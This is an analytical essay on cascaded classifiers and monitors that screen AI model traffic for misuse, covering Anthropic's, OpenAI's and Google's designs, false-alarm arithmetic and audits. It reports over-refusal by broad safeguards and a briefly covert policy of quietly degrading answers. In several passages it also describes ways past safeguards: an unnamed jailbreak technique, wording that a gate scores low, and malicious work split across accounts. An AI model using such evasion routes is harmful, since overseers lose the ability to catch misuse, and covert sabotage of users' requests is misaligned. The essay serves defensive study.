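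The obvious repair is to use the highest score anywhere in the input instead of the average. But a long input gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score by accident. A linear probe that took the maximum of a smoothed score, a method from Anthropic's earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, missed only 1.7% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long inputs. One of Google's own designs missed none and flagged 82%. (Google's linear probes may have been unusually weak, because the team had tuned its training process for larger ones. They also read a single layer, while Anthropic's standard probe reads all of them.)

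The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long inputs, although it had been trained only on short ones. Another probe, trained directly on long inputs, gave similar results, missing 1.3% of the attacks and flagging 1.2% of the ordinary inputs, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

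A threshold chosen on short prompts doesn't guarantee the same false-positive rate on long ones. The chosen probe's rate on ordinary traffic rose modestly, from 0.7% to 1.2%, but other probes with similar rates on short prompts became unusable. A developer who tested only on short prompts would not have known whether its probe would stay usable on long ones.

### One kind of harm at a time

Google's findings informed the probes that now screen requests to Gemini, but the error rates it published come from test sets, not live traffic. Its cascade also examines only the user's prompt, so the study doesn't show whether a second stage would help once the model has begun to answer.

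Each cascade covers a single family of harm. Anthropic's covers four kinds of weapon but produces one score and one decision, and Google's covers only cyberattacks. Neither team tested a gate that serves several category-specific classifiers. Such a gate might escalate biology questions well but security questions badly, or send an exchange to the wrong classifier. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending their probe to biological weapons would require separate training data, a separate policy and separate tests.

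False alarms could also add up across systems, as they did with the 40 specialists. If 40 systems each flag 0.05% of traffic, together they could flag up to 2%.

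## What happens when each kind of misuse has its own classifier?

When each kind of misuse has its own classifier, a developer can change the rules for biology and retrain that classifier without changing the one for cybersecurity. Anthropic did this in August 2026, and its 85% cut in biology fallbacks came from new rules and new training data. OpenAI's monitor for the GPT-5 generation instead starts with a gate that sorts by subject, which saves a lot of computing power but removes few false alarms.

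### OpenAI's subject gate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats gpt-5-thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for that capability level as a precaution. These safeguards include a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier acts as the gate by picking out content about biology, and a reasoning model then judges that content against OpenAI's written policy.

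Suppose 3% of the imaginary service's 10 million daily exchanges concern biology, and the reasoning model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless biology exchanges. Both figures are invented. The gate escalates 300,000 exchanges, about 3,000 of which become false alarms. Without the gate, the reasoning model would also have to read the other 9.7 million exchanges. It would rarely mistake a recipe or a tax question for weapons work, perhaps once in 100,000 times, which would add only about 97 false alarms. The gate reduces the reasoning model's work by 97% but false alarms by only about 3%.

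This is the case of near-complete overlap described earlier, because almost everything that a judge of biological harm could wrongly flag is about biology. Any real reduction in false alarms has to come from the reasoning model. The false alarms are also unevenly spread across users. In this example the system wrongly flags 0.03% of all traffic, but a biology student's exchanges are about 30 times as likely to be flagged as the average exchange.

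OpenAI reports a precision of 0.647 for the reasoning model on hard prompts, but that figure alone isn't enough to judge the model, because precision depends on how many of the prompts were harmful. If half were harmful and the model caught 80% of them, it must have flagged about 44% of the harmless ones. If only a tenth were harmful, the same precision and recall would mean it flagged about 5% of the harmless ones.

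By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was using the arrangement for chemistry and cybersecurity as well. Cybersecurity is probably the harder subject to gate. Few people bring up virology by accident, but programmers deal with passwords, permissions and bugs all day, so a gate that catches everything related to security will escalate a lot of ordinary programming conversations.

OpenAI also changed the answers that the monitor checks. It trained the GPT-5 models with a method it calls safe completion, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within policy. OpenAI argues in the system card that choosing only between answering and refusing works badly for dual-use subjects, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. It found that gpt-5-thinking was more helpful than the earlier o3 model and that its remaining failures were less severe. A general explanation of how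 venom lowers blood pressure should also be less likely than a detailed one to trigger the monitor, but OpenAI's comparison measured the model's answers, not the monitor's errors.

### Fable 5's classifiers, and whether they share a gate

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for several subjects. The launch announcement lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also lists one for frontier AI development, which covers work such as building the software that trains very large models or designing the chips they run on. These all run alongside an older classifier for chemical and biological weapons, so a biology question may have to pass two classifiers with different rules.

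The safeguard for AI development originally worked in secret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the first version of the policy, under which Anthropic would quietly make the model less effective, for instance by modifying the user's prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within 48 hours Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. Secrecy would also have hidden false alarms, because a researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have seen only a poor answer, not a mistake they could report.

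For cybersecurity, the system card describes a probe followed by a second classifier, like the cascade Anthropic built for weapons. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers share that probe, have their own probes, or run without a gate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, describes the cybersecurity probe slightly differently, saying that it escalates traffic it flags "as cyber related". This may be only looser wording. If the design did change, the gate now detects a subject rather than harm, which would fit poorly with the rest of the cascade because the probe's output still counts towards the final decision. A probe that detected only the subject would count against every security question, including harmless ones.

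Separate gates would need little computation. Forty linear probes would together use only about 0.2% of the computation of a single 4-billion-parameter classifier, based on Anthropic's earlier estimate for Gemma 3 27B. The later stages would need no more computation than with a shared gate. If 40 gates each escalate 5% of traffic to their own specialist, the imaginary service runs 20 million specialist checks a day. It runs the same number if one shared gate escalates 5% of traffic to all 40 specialists. A shared gate saves computation only if it also chooses which specialist to use, but it could then choose the wrong one.

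The final decisions are separate for different kinds of misuse, however the gates are arranged. Anthropic planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. When the API, the interface that developers build on, returns a response to a blocked request, it names the category. Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests in place of Fable 5.1, while Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests.

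### False alarms at launch

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Its earlier weapons cascade refused 0.05% of queries, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries. If a typical session had 20 queries, each equally and independently likely to trigger a fallback, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of queries triggered one. That is about five times the earlier rate, though the Fable 5 classifiers cover a much wider range of misuse. Both figures are flag rates, so they include requests that Anthropic meant to stop.

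Users quickly noticed how broad the safeguards were. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that examples of triggered cybersecurity and biology filters were spreading online and judged that the filters "appear quite sensitive". Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, though it had deliberately made the biology safeguards broad.

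The effect of a flag depended on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. API customers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. These differences also complicated independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, most evaluators used the API, where a flagged test question produced no answer. Those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search separate logs to learn which model had answered.

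Anthropic's own benchmark results show the effect too. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic scored Fable 5 zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1% overall, and Fable 5.1 later scored 31.4%. Some of that gain may come from fewer interventions, but Anthropic doesn't separate this from improvements in the model itself.

The cybersecurity classifiers that raised these false alarms also caught nearly all the plainly offensive work in Anthropic's tests. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. Nobody was trying to disguise the attacks, so recall is likely to be lower in real use.

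### A stricter cybersecurity classifier in July

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

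Anthropic said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. So programmers got more false alarms because of one bypass, which may not have been very dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

Separate classifiers at least limited the damage to one subject. A doctor asking Fable 5 about a drug interaction had no reason to notice that Anthropic had tightened the rules on software vulnerabilities. If a single model had been trained on all categories, the same new training examples could also have changed its decisions about biology, and Anthropic would have had to retest every category before restoring access.

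### Why the August update helped some users more than others

The biology update went in the other direction. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of rules that separates restricted from allowed content. The company described harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. An earlier weapons classifier had improved in much the same way when Anthropic trained it on more harmless topics.

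Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement has no recall figures for either version. Some of the 85% fall could therefore come from missed misuse, though probably not much, because the launch version had stopped almost all biology questions and most people who ask about something like a blood test have no harmful intent.

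Fallbacks of every kind, not only those for biology, reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the API. If the update cut biology fallbacks by 85% on each product and changed nothing else, these figures reveal how large a part biology played before:

biology's earlier share = fall in all fallbacks / 0.85

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
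|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | about 79% | about 36% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | about 4% |
| API | 7% | about 8% | about 1% |

On Claude.ai, where people ask about symptoms and homework, most fallbacks had been for biology. On Claude Code, 83 of every 100 fallbacks remained after the update, so a programmer would hardly have noticed the change. Most of the remaining fallbacks were presumably for cybersecurity.

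The shares are estimates, and the scope of the 85% reduction is somewhat unclear. Anthropic first applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less than 85%, biology's earlier share must have been larger than the table shows. On Claude.ai, it would have been between 79% and 100%.

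A single rate for the whole service would have hidden all this. A developer that wants to reduce false alarms for programmers needs the rate for each category on each product, but Anthropic has published only the changes.

### Fewer mistakes, or a different rule?

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with revised cybersecurity safeguards. It said in one part of the announcement that they "block 60% fewer false positives" and in another that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These claims differ because interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives. Anthropic had also started to allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of the eliminated interventions had been correct under the old rules.

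The distinction hardly matters to a user whose work now goes through, but it is very important to anyone trying to learn how to build a better classifier, because a developer can always reduce flags by permitting more.

The Fable 5.1 system card has better evidence that some mistaken blocks disappeared. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions where the work was purely defensive, such as writing secure code or patching a known flaw. Both sets of rules were meant to allow these sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5 did.

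Over the same period, recall on Anthropic's own test of harmful requests stayed at or near its maximum. This is only partly reassuring, because when a classifier flags everything in a test, the test can't show whether a revision has made the classifier slightly worse on harder cases.

### The argument over a wide safety margin

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic later published the four tiers behind it:

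| Tier | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, data theft, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Often allow, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

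There are two arguments for the margin. A classifier is least reliable near its threshold, so setting the threshold to block some harmless requests too makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past safeguards, and one that makes requests look only a little safer than they are unlocks tasks inside the margin but leaves the dangerous ones blocked. Anthropic says this is what happened with the Amazon technique.

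The Amazon case is also an argument against the margin. If weaker models will do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 doesn't stop an attacker, who can use one of them instead. Defenders can also switch to a weaker model, and in Anthropic's apps the fallback does this automatically. Blocking hurts defenders more on the API, where a security tool may stop halfway through a scan.

A wider margin does not help people whose ordinary work is in the high-risk tier. A penetration tester breaks into a company's systems at the company's request, using the same commands a criminal would use. Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimate case differs in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and that neither is reliably visible in an exchange. Anyone can claim to have permission, and the Fable 5.1 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than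 Opus 5 did.

A verifier that reads the same conversation can't correct this kind of false alarm, however capable it is, because the conversation doesn't contain the deciding fact. Anthropic establishes that fact outside the conversation. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers looser safeguards on certain Opus and Sonnet models, and a similar programme for the life sciences has begun to give researchers access to Mythos 5.1.

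This seems the right reply in principle, but in September it covered few people. Anthropic had promised Mythos-class models to the cybersecurity programme only "in the near future", and Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. Until verification is available to freelancers, small firms and people outside the United States, a rule meant to stop attackers will restrict them too.

A developer can avoid some disputes by choosing a rule that a classifier can apply. Anthropic originally wanted Fable 5 to find only vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find. But nobody can tell from a request to check code whether the code contains such a vulnerability, because the request is meant to find that out. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code and continued to block them in compiled programs, which people outside a company are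 more likely to have than its source code. A classifier can usually distinguish the two.

In Anthropic's test of the new rule, Fable 5.1 blocked defensive vulnerability-finding less often than Fable 5 and about as often as Opus 5. Anthropic drew the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the test could not include requests that the probes missed. The rule also still stops some honest people, such as a hospital technician checking old software whose source code is lost, and Anthropic's definition counts this as a correct flag.

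### One classifier or many?

When each kind of misuse has its own classifier, each classifier needs a defined scope. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier covers phishing that delivers malware, but not fraud without malware. Some of the related subjects it leaves out have their own classifiers, and others have none. Some requests are hard to assign to one classifier. For example, someone who asks for a convincing email from a bank may not say what the link in it will do. If fraud has its own classifier, both classifiers might flag the email, or both might score it as out of scope.

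Distinctions within a category can be just as fine. Debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse engineering it (taking it apart to see how it works) is benign. An analyst who has to repair a damaged sample to make it run is doing both.

A single model that covers every category has no such gaps, and it can use the whole exchange to choose a label. It also avoids adding up the false alarms of dozens of independent classifiers. But its developer can't easily loosen the rules on biology without retesting the model on fraud, or switch off one category for a verified user without affecting how the model sorts the rest.

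*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a multi-category design at Anthropic. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computing power because the model has already processed the conversation.

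On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger language model, prompted as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day on the imaginary service. That is far too many for blocking, and the assessment comes too late to block the answer. But the assessment can help reviewers decide what to read first if it includes a priority score.

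The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it isn't strictly recall. If the stronger classifier missed some misuse that Claude noticed, Claude's correct flag would have counted as a false positive. The result also doesn't show whether specialist classifiers would have done better on the same conversations.

A third option is a language model that reads a written policy each time it judges an exchange, as OpenAI's reasoning monitor does. The developer can change a rule by editing the text, whereas Anthropic needed weeks to write new rules, generate data and retrain. The edited policy would still need testing, since wording that seems clearer to its author may not help the model apply the rule.

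Such a model is also not always more accurate than a trained classifier. In the Google and Reflection AI tests on cyberattacks, the model did better on some kinds of prompts and the classifier did better on others.

None of these experiments varies only the number of categories each classifier covers. Doing so would mean training a group of specialists and a single multi-category classifier from the same base model on the same labelled exchanges, then comparing false alarms in each category at the same recall. Anthropic uses both kinds together. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used the findings to improve its other classifiers.

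## Can a staged classifier catch rare and changing misuse?

Rare misuse and new misuse are hard to catch for different reasons. The specialist for a rare category has few examples to learn from, although the gate can learn from examples of every category. The gate may pass a new kind of misuse as benign, in which case no specialist receives it. Developers can reduce both problems, but some remedies cause many false alarms.

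### Few examples of each kind

Suppose a developer has 50 harmful examples in each of 40 categories. The gate can train on all 2,000 examples, but each specialist can train on only the 50 in its category. If ten of the 50 toxin examples happen to mention snakes, the toxin specialist may learn to treat snakes as a sign of misuse, and it will then flag the pharmacology student's question about venom.

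Pooling helps only if the categories have something in common. In Kus and colleagues' test on the gas pipeline data, training on six attack classes barely helped the classifier detect the seventh. A gate built on a language model should do better, because the model was trained on text about most subjects before being given any labelled examples.

Real training data are also very uneven. *SingGuard* (2026), a classifier for text and images, describes public safety data as long-tailed, meaning a few categories have most of the examples. Alboushy and colleagues had 26,558 events of their most common web attack and only 300 of their rarest, about 190 of them for training. They gave each attack type 1,250 training events by discarding most of the common ones and interpolating between similar rare ones. This stops a classifier from ignoring the rare types. But an interpolated event lies between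 attacks already in the data, so it can't train the classifier to recognize a new tactic.

### Retraining after the attacks change

Alboushy and colleagues also tested how their two-stage detector handles new attacks. They trained it on normal traffic and three attack types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) and web scanning. They then introduced brute-force password guessing, broken authentication and sensitive data exposure, and retrained both stages, once on the new data alone and once on the old and new data together.

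| F1 on | Before retraining | Retrained on new data | Retrained on old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three attack types | 0.905 | not reported | 0.817 |
| Three new attack types | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| All six | 0.596 | 0.695 | 0.811 |

Part of the fall to 0.465 was unavoidable because the second classifier had no labels for the new attack types. It would have misnamed them even if the gate had flagged every one. The F1 score doesn't separate misnamed attacks from missed ones or show what happened to false alarms.

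Keeping the old data clearly helped, but the detector still did worse on the original three attack types than it had before retraining. Alboushy and colleagues attribute this to balancing six attack types instead of three during training. The experiment provides little evidence about rare attacks, because 93% of the new events belonged to one type, sensitive data exposure.

The method also relies on analysts to notice the problem. They add and correct labels, and once a day the system measures its accuracy on everything they have labelled and retrains if the result is below 90%. An attack that the gate has passed as normal affects this test only if an analyst finds it. The 90% threshold may also be too strict. Alboushy and colleagues compare F1 scores with it, and by that measure even the retrained detector would fail the next day's test.

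### Confident mistakes never reach the second stage

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* shows how a gate can stop new attacks from reaching a classifier that might have caught them. Its pipeline detects jailbreaks in three stages: a list of suspicious text patterns, a classifier based on word frequencies, and a small neural network. The word-frequency classifier's classification is final when its score is below 0.35 or above 0.65, and only the prompts in between go on to the neural network.

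The researchers drew their prompts from nine public collections. The word-frequency classifier caught 96% of attacks when its training data included all nine collections, but 26% when it was trained on four and tested on the other five.

The test on the five new collections had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The first two stages missed 2,307 of the attacks. The neural network caught 397 of those, which raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573 but left 1,910 attacks undetected. False alarms rose from three to seven.

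The paper reports that 72% of the attacks received a confident "benign" label and so avoided escalation. That figure is too high because it includes every attack the first two stages missed, even the 397 that must have been escalated because the neural network later caught them. The share that avoided escalation is at most 60%, which would still be most of the attacks.

When the neural network ran on every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the attacks but also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its recall is probably inflated, because the network appears to have trained on prompts from all nine collections. In the same paper, Google's Gemma 2 2B caught 66.5% of the attacks after training on the four collections and at least 99% after training on a mixture of all nine. That mixture probably included many of the test prompts.

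Escalating a wider range of gate scores to the later stages helps, but only with mistakes near the middle of the scale. Widening the range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the pipeline's F1 on the new collections from 0.478 to 0.573. An attack that the gate scores at 0.02 would still get through, so an attacker can avoid the later stages by finding wording that the gate scores low.

The paper's results for disguised text may be another example. On prompts with misspellings and hidden characters, the pipeline has an F1 of 0.941 in the main text, while a similar pipeline with the same escalation range has an F1 of 0.429 in an appendix. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the word-frequency classifier was trained on disguised prompts for only one of the tests.

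### Does a written policy solve the problem?

These failures fit the argument Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made about intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble what it has seen than at finding anomalies. A spam filter works well because it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. A detector meant to find new attacks has no examples of them, so it has to assume that whatever looks abnormal is an attack. Alboushy and colleagues cite the paper to make the related point that researchers usually test classifiers as if the classes were known, balanced and unchanging, but real network traffic meets none of these conditions.

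A language model that classifies exchanges using a written policy, as OpenAI's monitor does, may not need labelled examples of fraud or poisons, because it was already trained on a great deal of text about both.

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, tested this at Meta on ads whose landing pages don't deliver what the ad promises. One language model received only the written policy. The team also built a two-part system in which one model summarises the ad and its landing page and another compares the summaries with the policy. They trained this system both with and without real examples of misleading ads.

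| | Misleading ads caught | Legitimate ads wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only, no training | 96.7% | 47.6% |
| Trained on real legitimate ads and synthetic misleading ones | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| Trained on real ads of both kinds, plus synthetic ones | 93.3% | 19.5% |

The model that had only the policy recognised nearly all the violations, which you wouldn't expect from Sommer and Paxson's argument. But it also flagged almost half of the legitimate ads, probably because it lacked information about what honest advertising looks like in practice, such as how loosely a harmless ad can match its landing page. Dividing the work between two models didn't help without training, as the two-part system still flagged 48.3% of legitimate ads.

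A written policy reduces the need for harmful examples, but a model must still learn to distinguish misuse from ordinary behaviour. A policy also covers only misuse that somebody has thought of, so it helps more with rare categories than with new ones.

Some developers train a classifier to apply any definition they supply later, including definitions that were not in its training data. For *Shieldstral* (2026), a language model rewrites a harmless text so that it violates one category but not a closely related one. The classifier learns to answer "yes" when asked about the first category and "no" when asked about the second. This should suit a service with dozens of similar categories, where a classifier for one category can otherwise raise a false alarm over something that belongs to another.

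### Writing the missing examples

In the Meta test, synthetic violations were almost as useful as real ones. Using real misleading ads lowered the share of legitimate ads wrongly flagged by only 2.5 percentage points. That difference may be chance, because the share moved by as much as 11 points between rounds of training. But the test covers only one kind of violation, which is easy to imagine. A language model may be much worse at inventing realistic requests for weapons help, because its safety training interferes or because few real examples exist to imitate.

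Synthetic data can also cause false alarms. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a model simply asked for unsafe examples applies its own definition of unsafe instead of the developer's policy, and often produces harmless text. Training on that text leads to over-refusal. *BARRED* (2026), which generates training data for custom policies, warns that the outputs also tend to cluster around a few typical answers, so 5,000 examples may contain far fewer distinct ideas. *SingGuard* addresses the first problem by having each combined example labelled again independently and keeping it only if the labels match.

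Generated prompts also look tidier than real requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a classifier may learn the generator's style instead of the policy. If every harmful example is synthetic and every harmless one is real, the classifier may treat tidy writing as a sign of misuse. The paper therefore bases both its harmful and its harmless prompts on the length, tone and vocabulary of real requests.

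Developers can use the same technique to write harmless examples that look harmful. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier with 51 subcategories. About half of its 78,358 training examples are synthetic. The team also generated 6,400 cases designed to be difficult, including 2,500 safe documents that look dangerous and 3,000 dangerous ones that look safe.

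Difficult harmless examples can't replace ordinary ones, however. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a classifier whose harmless training examples were all drawn from 450 requests containing alarming words. It gave 7–11% of ordinary WildChat prompts scores near the maximum of 1. To limit these false alarms, its threshold had to rise to 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%. Adding ordinary harmless text to the training data solved the problem. Increasing the number of requests with alarming words from 450 to 1,500 brought no further benefit.

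The ordinary text also has to resemble the service's own traffic. In an earlier version of that experiment, the harmless prompts came from OpenAssistant, a different public collection, but the thresholds were still set on WildChat. Every version of the classifier needed a threshold above 0.99, and one performed worse than before training.

### Training a gate only on normal traffic

A developer could train the gate without harmful examples by teaching it to recognise normal traffic and escalate everything else. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built such a detector from about 40,000 safe prompts. Three language models turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then measures how closely the prompt sits among the safe prompts nearest to it, and flags it if the result would be unusual for a safe prompt.

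They report how many safe prompts the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. For two versions of the detector, the results were:

| Harmful material | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic comments and hate speech, six collections | 2–21% |
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks, six collections | 16–88% |

Style probably explains much of the difference. The safe prompts in the test came from the same sources as those in training, and most of them are instructions to a chatbot. Angry social media comments look nothing like these prompts, regardless of their content. A politely worded request for something dangerous looks much more like them, and AI developers worry most about this kind of misuse.

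Used as a gate, such a detector can make far more errors than would be acceptable in a classifier that blocks exchanges. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would escalate about 200,000 benign exchanges a day on the imaginary service, fewer than the 500,000 in the earlier example. At 88%, it would escalate 8.8 million and would barely work as a gate. The extra escalations would also fall on people with unusual interests, whose exchanges the specialists would then be more likely to flag wrongly.

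Harmless prompts that look harmful are hard to classify here too. On OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals, Ganguly and colleagues' detector had a false-positive rate of 22–25%, compared with 15% for Meta's Llama Guard 3, which is trained on a fixed list of harm categories. *SelfGuard* (2026), which looks for deviations in combinations of images and text, wrongly flagged 18% of harmless inputs that contained alarming words, while the detectors it was compared with flagged between 45% and 82%. It flagged 3.7% of inputs whose only oddity was a slight mismatch between the image and the text.

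### An output for "unknown misuse"

Even if the gate escalates a new kind of misuse, the 40 specialist classifiers may miss it. Each can label the exchange "benign" because it falls outside that classifier's category, and the system then lets it through. An "unknown misuse" output is meant to catch these cases.

An "unknown misuse" output needs its own evidence that something harmful is happening, beyond the fact that no specialist recognised the exchange. In the earlier example, the gate escalates 500,000 benign exchanges a day, and the specialists clear nearly all of them. If the system treated everything they cleared as unknown misuse, it would bring back almost all of the gate's mistakes as false alarms.

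An input's distance from the known categories is weak evidence of misuse. OpenMax, an established method, uses this distance to add an "unknown" class to a classifier. Ganguly and colleagues adapted it for comparison. At 95% recall, it flagged 94–100% of safe prompts, no better than flagging 95% of all prompts at random. This test applied OpenMax to general-purpose representations of text, so it might do better on top of a classifier trained to detect misuse.

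*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* seems to be weak evidence of how badly a fixed list can fail without such an output. In its tests, Llama Guard 3 caught no attacks. The researchers say this is because the model's 14 categories don't include jailbreaks. That is hard to believe, because the tests included AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of openly harmful requests, and Ganguly and colleagues' scores for the same model imply that it catches at least three quarters of each. A fault in the test seems more likely, although the paper rules that out.

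A language model could instead flag any exchange that would help someone cause serious harm, whatever the category. This is close to using a policy without examples, so the Meta result suggests high recall and many false alarms. Sending flagged exchanges to a human reviewer would be safer than blocking them automatically, but if the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 500,000, reviewers would have 5,000 extra cases a day.

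### Auditing what the gate passed

If the gate passes an exchange as harmless, the later classifiers can't catch any misuse in it. To find what the gate missed, a developer has to examine some of the passed exchanges, and the simplest way is to choose them at random. This audit doesn't inconvenience users unless the developer acts on a mistaken finding.

Random audits of the exchanges the gate passes are a reasonable way to discover a large misuse campaign, but they have almost no chance of catching a rare one. On the imaginary service, the gate passes about 9.5 million exchanges a day, five of them harmful. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these at random each day would find one harmful exchange about every five years. If the gate also missed a new kind of misuse 10,000 times a day, they would find about one example a day.

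A language model can read much more. Suppose it checks 1% of the passed traffic, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the new misuse occurs 1,000 times a day. It would find about nine examples a day, along with about 95 false alarms. If there were only the original five harmful exchanges a day, it would find one roughly every three weeks, along with about 2,000 false alarms. These calculations also assume that the model can recognise the new misuse.

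Developers don't seem to have published results from random audits of this kind. The closest evidence is the misuse Anthropic found through self-assessment, which doesn't depend on a gate.

A detector of unusual prompts might work better for choosing which exchanges to audit than as a gate. If it caught 95% of new misuse while flagging 20% of benign traffic, auditors who sampled only flagged exchanges would find new misuse almost five times as often as if they sampled from all traffic. A 20% false alarm rate would be far too high for blocking, but in an audit a flag only makes an exchange eligible for review.

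### Adding a category without disturbing the others

When an audit finds a new kind of misuse, the developer has to extend the system to detect it. Retraining a shared model to do this can make it worse at detecting the kinds it already covers. The neural network in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* first learned to detect hate speech, toxic comments and personal data, and then jailbreaks. The second round of training cut its F1 on toxic comments from 0.628 to 0.301. The published precision and recall imply that the retrained network wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless comments. Its performance on personal data barely changed, so the damage was also hard to predict.

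Mixing old examples into the new training data limits this kind of forgetting. It helped Alboushy and colleagues, but their detector still got worse on the original attacks. Training a separate specialist classifier leaves the others unchanged.

A new specialist classifier behind an old gate receives only what that gate already escalates, which may include almost none of the new misuse. Retraining a shared gate can change what every other specialist receives, so the developer has to test all the categories again. The developer can avoid this retesting by giving the new category its own gate.

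The new category will still add false alarms, and its gate may not remove many of them. With only a handful of examples, the developer would probably train the gate and the specialist on the same data, so the two would likely make many of the same mistakes.

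## Does looking at an account's history help more than adding a stage?

An account's history can help more than another stage when misuse is spread over many requests, because a second classifier that reads the same single exchange gets little new evidence. History is less reliable for cutting false alarms. Acting only on repeated flags protects most users, but biologists and security staff can still be flagged repeatedly for harmless work.

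### Misuse that no single exchange reveals

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. No single exchange revealed the deception, or that the studio was making money from it.

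Other attackers deliberately split up their work. An Iranian group or individual used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to get Claude's help building malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the attacker broke the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

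These are operations that Anthropic found, so they can't show how many it missed. Anthropic published no error rates for the methods it used to find them.

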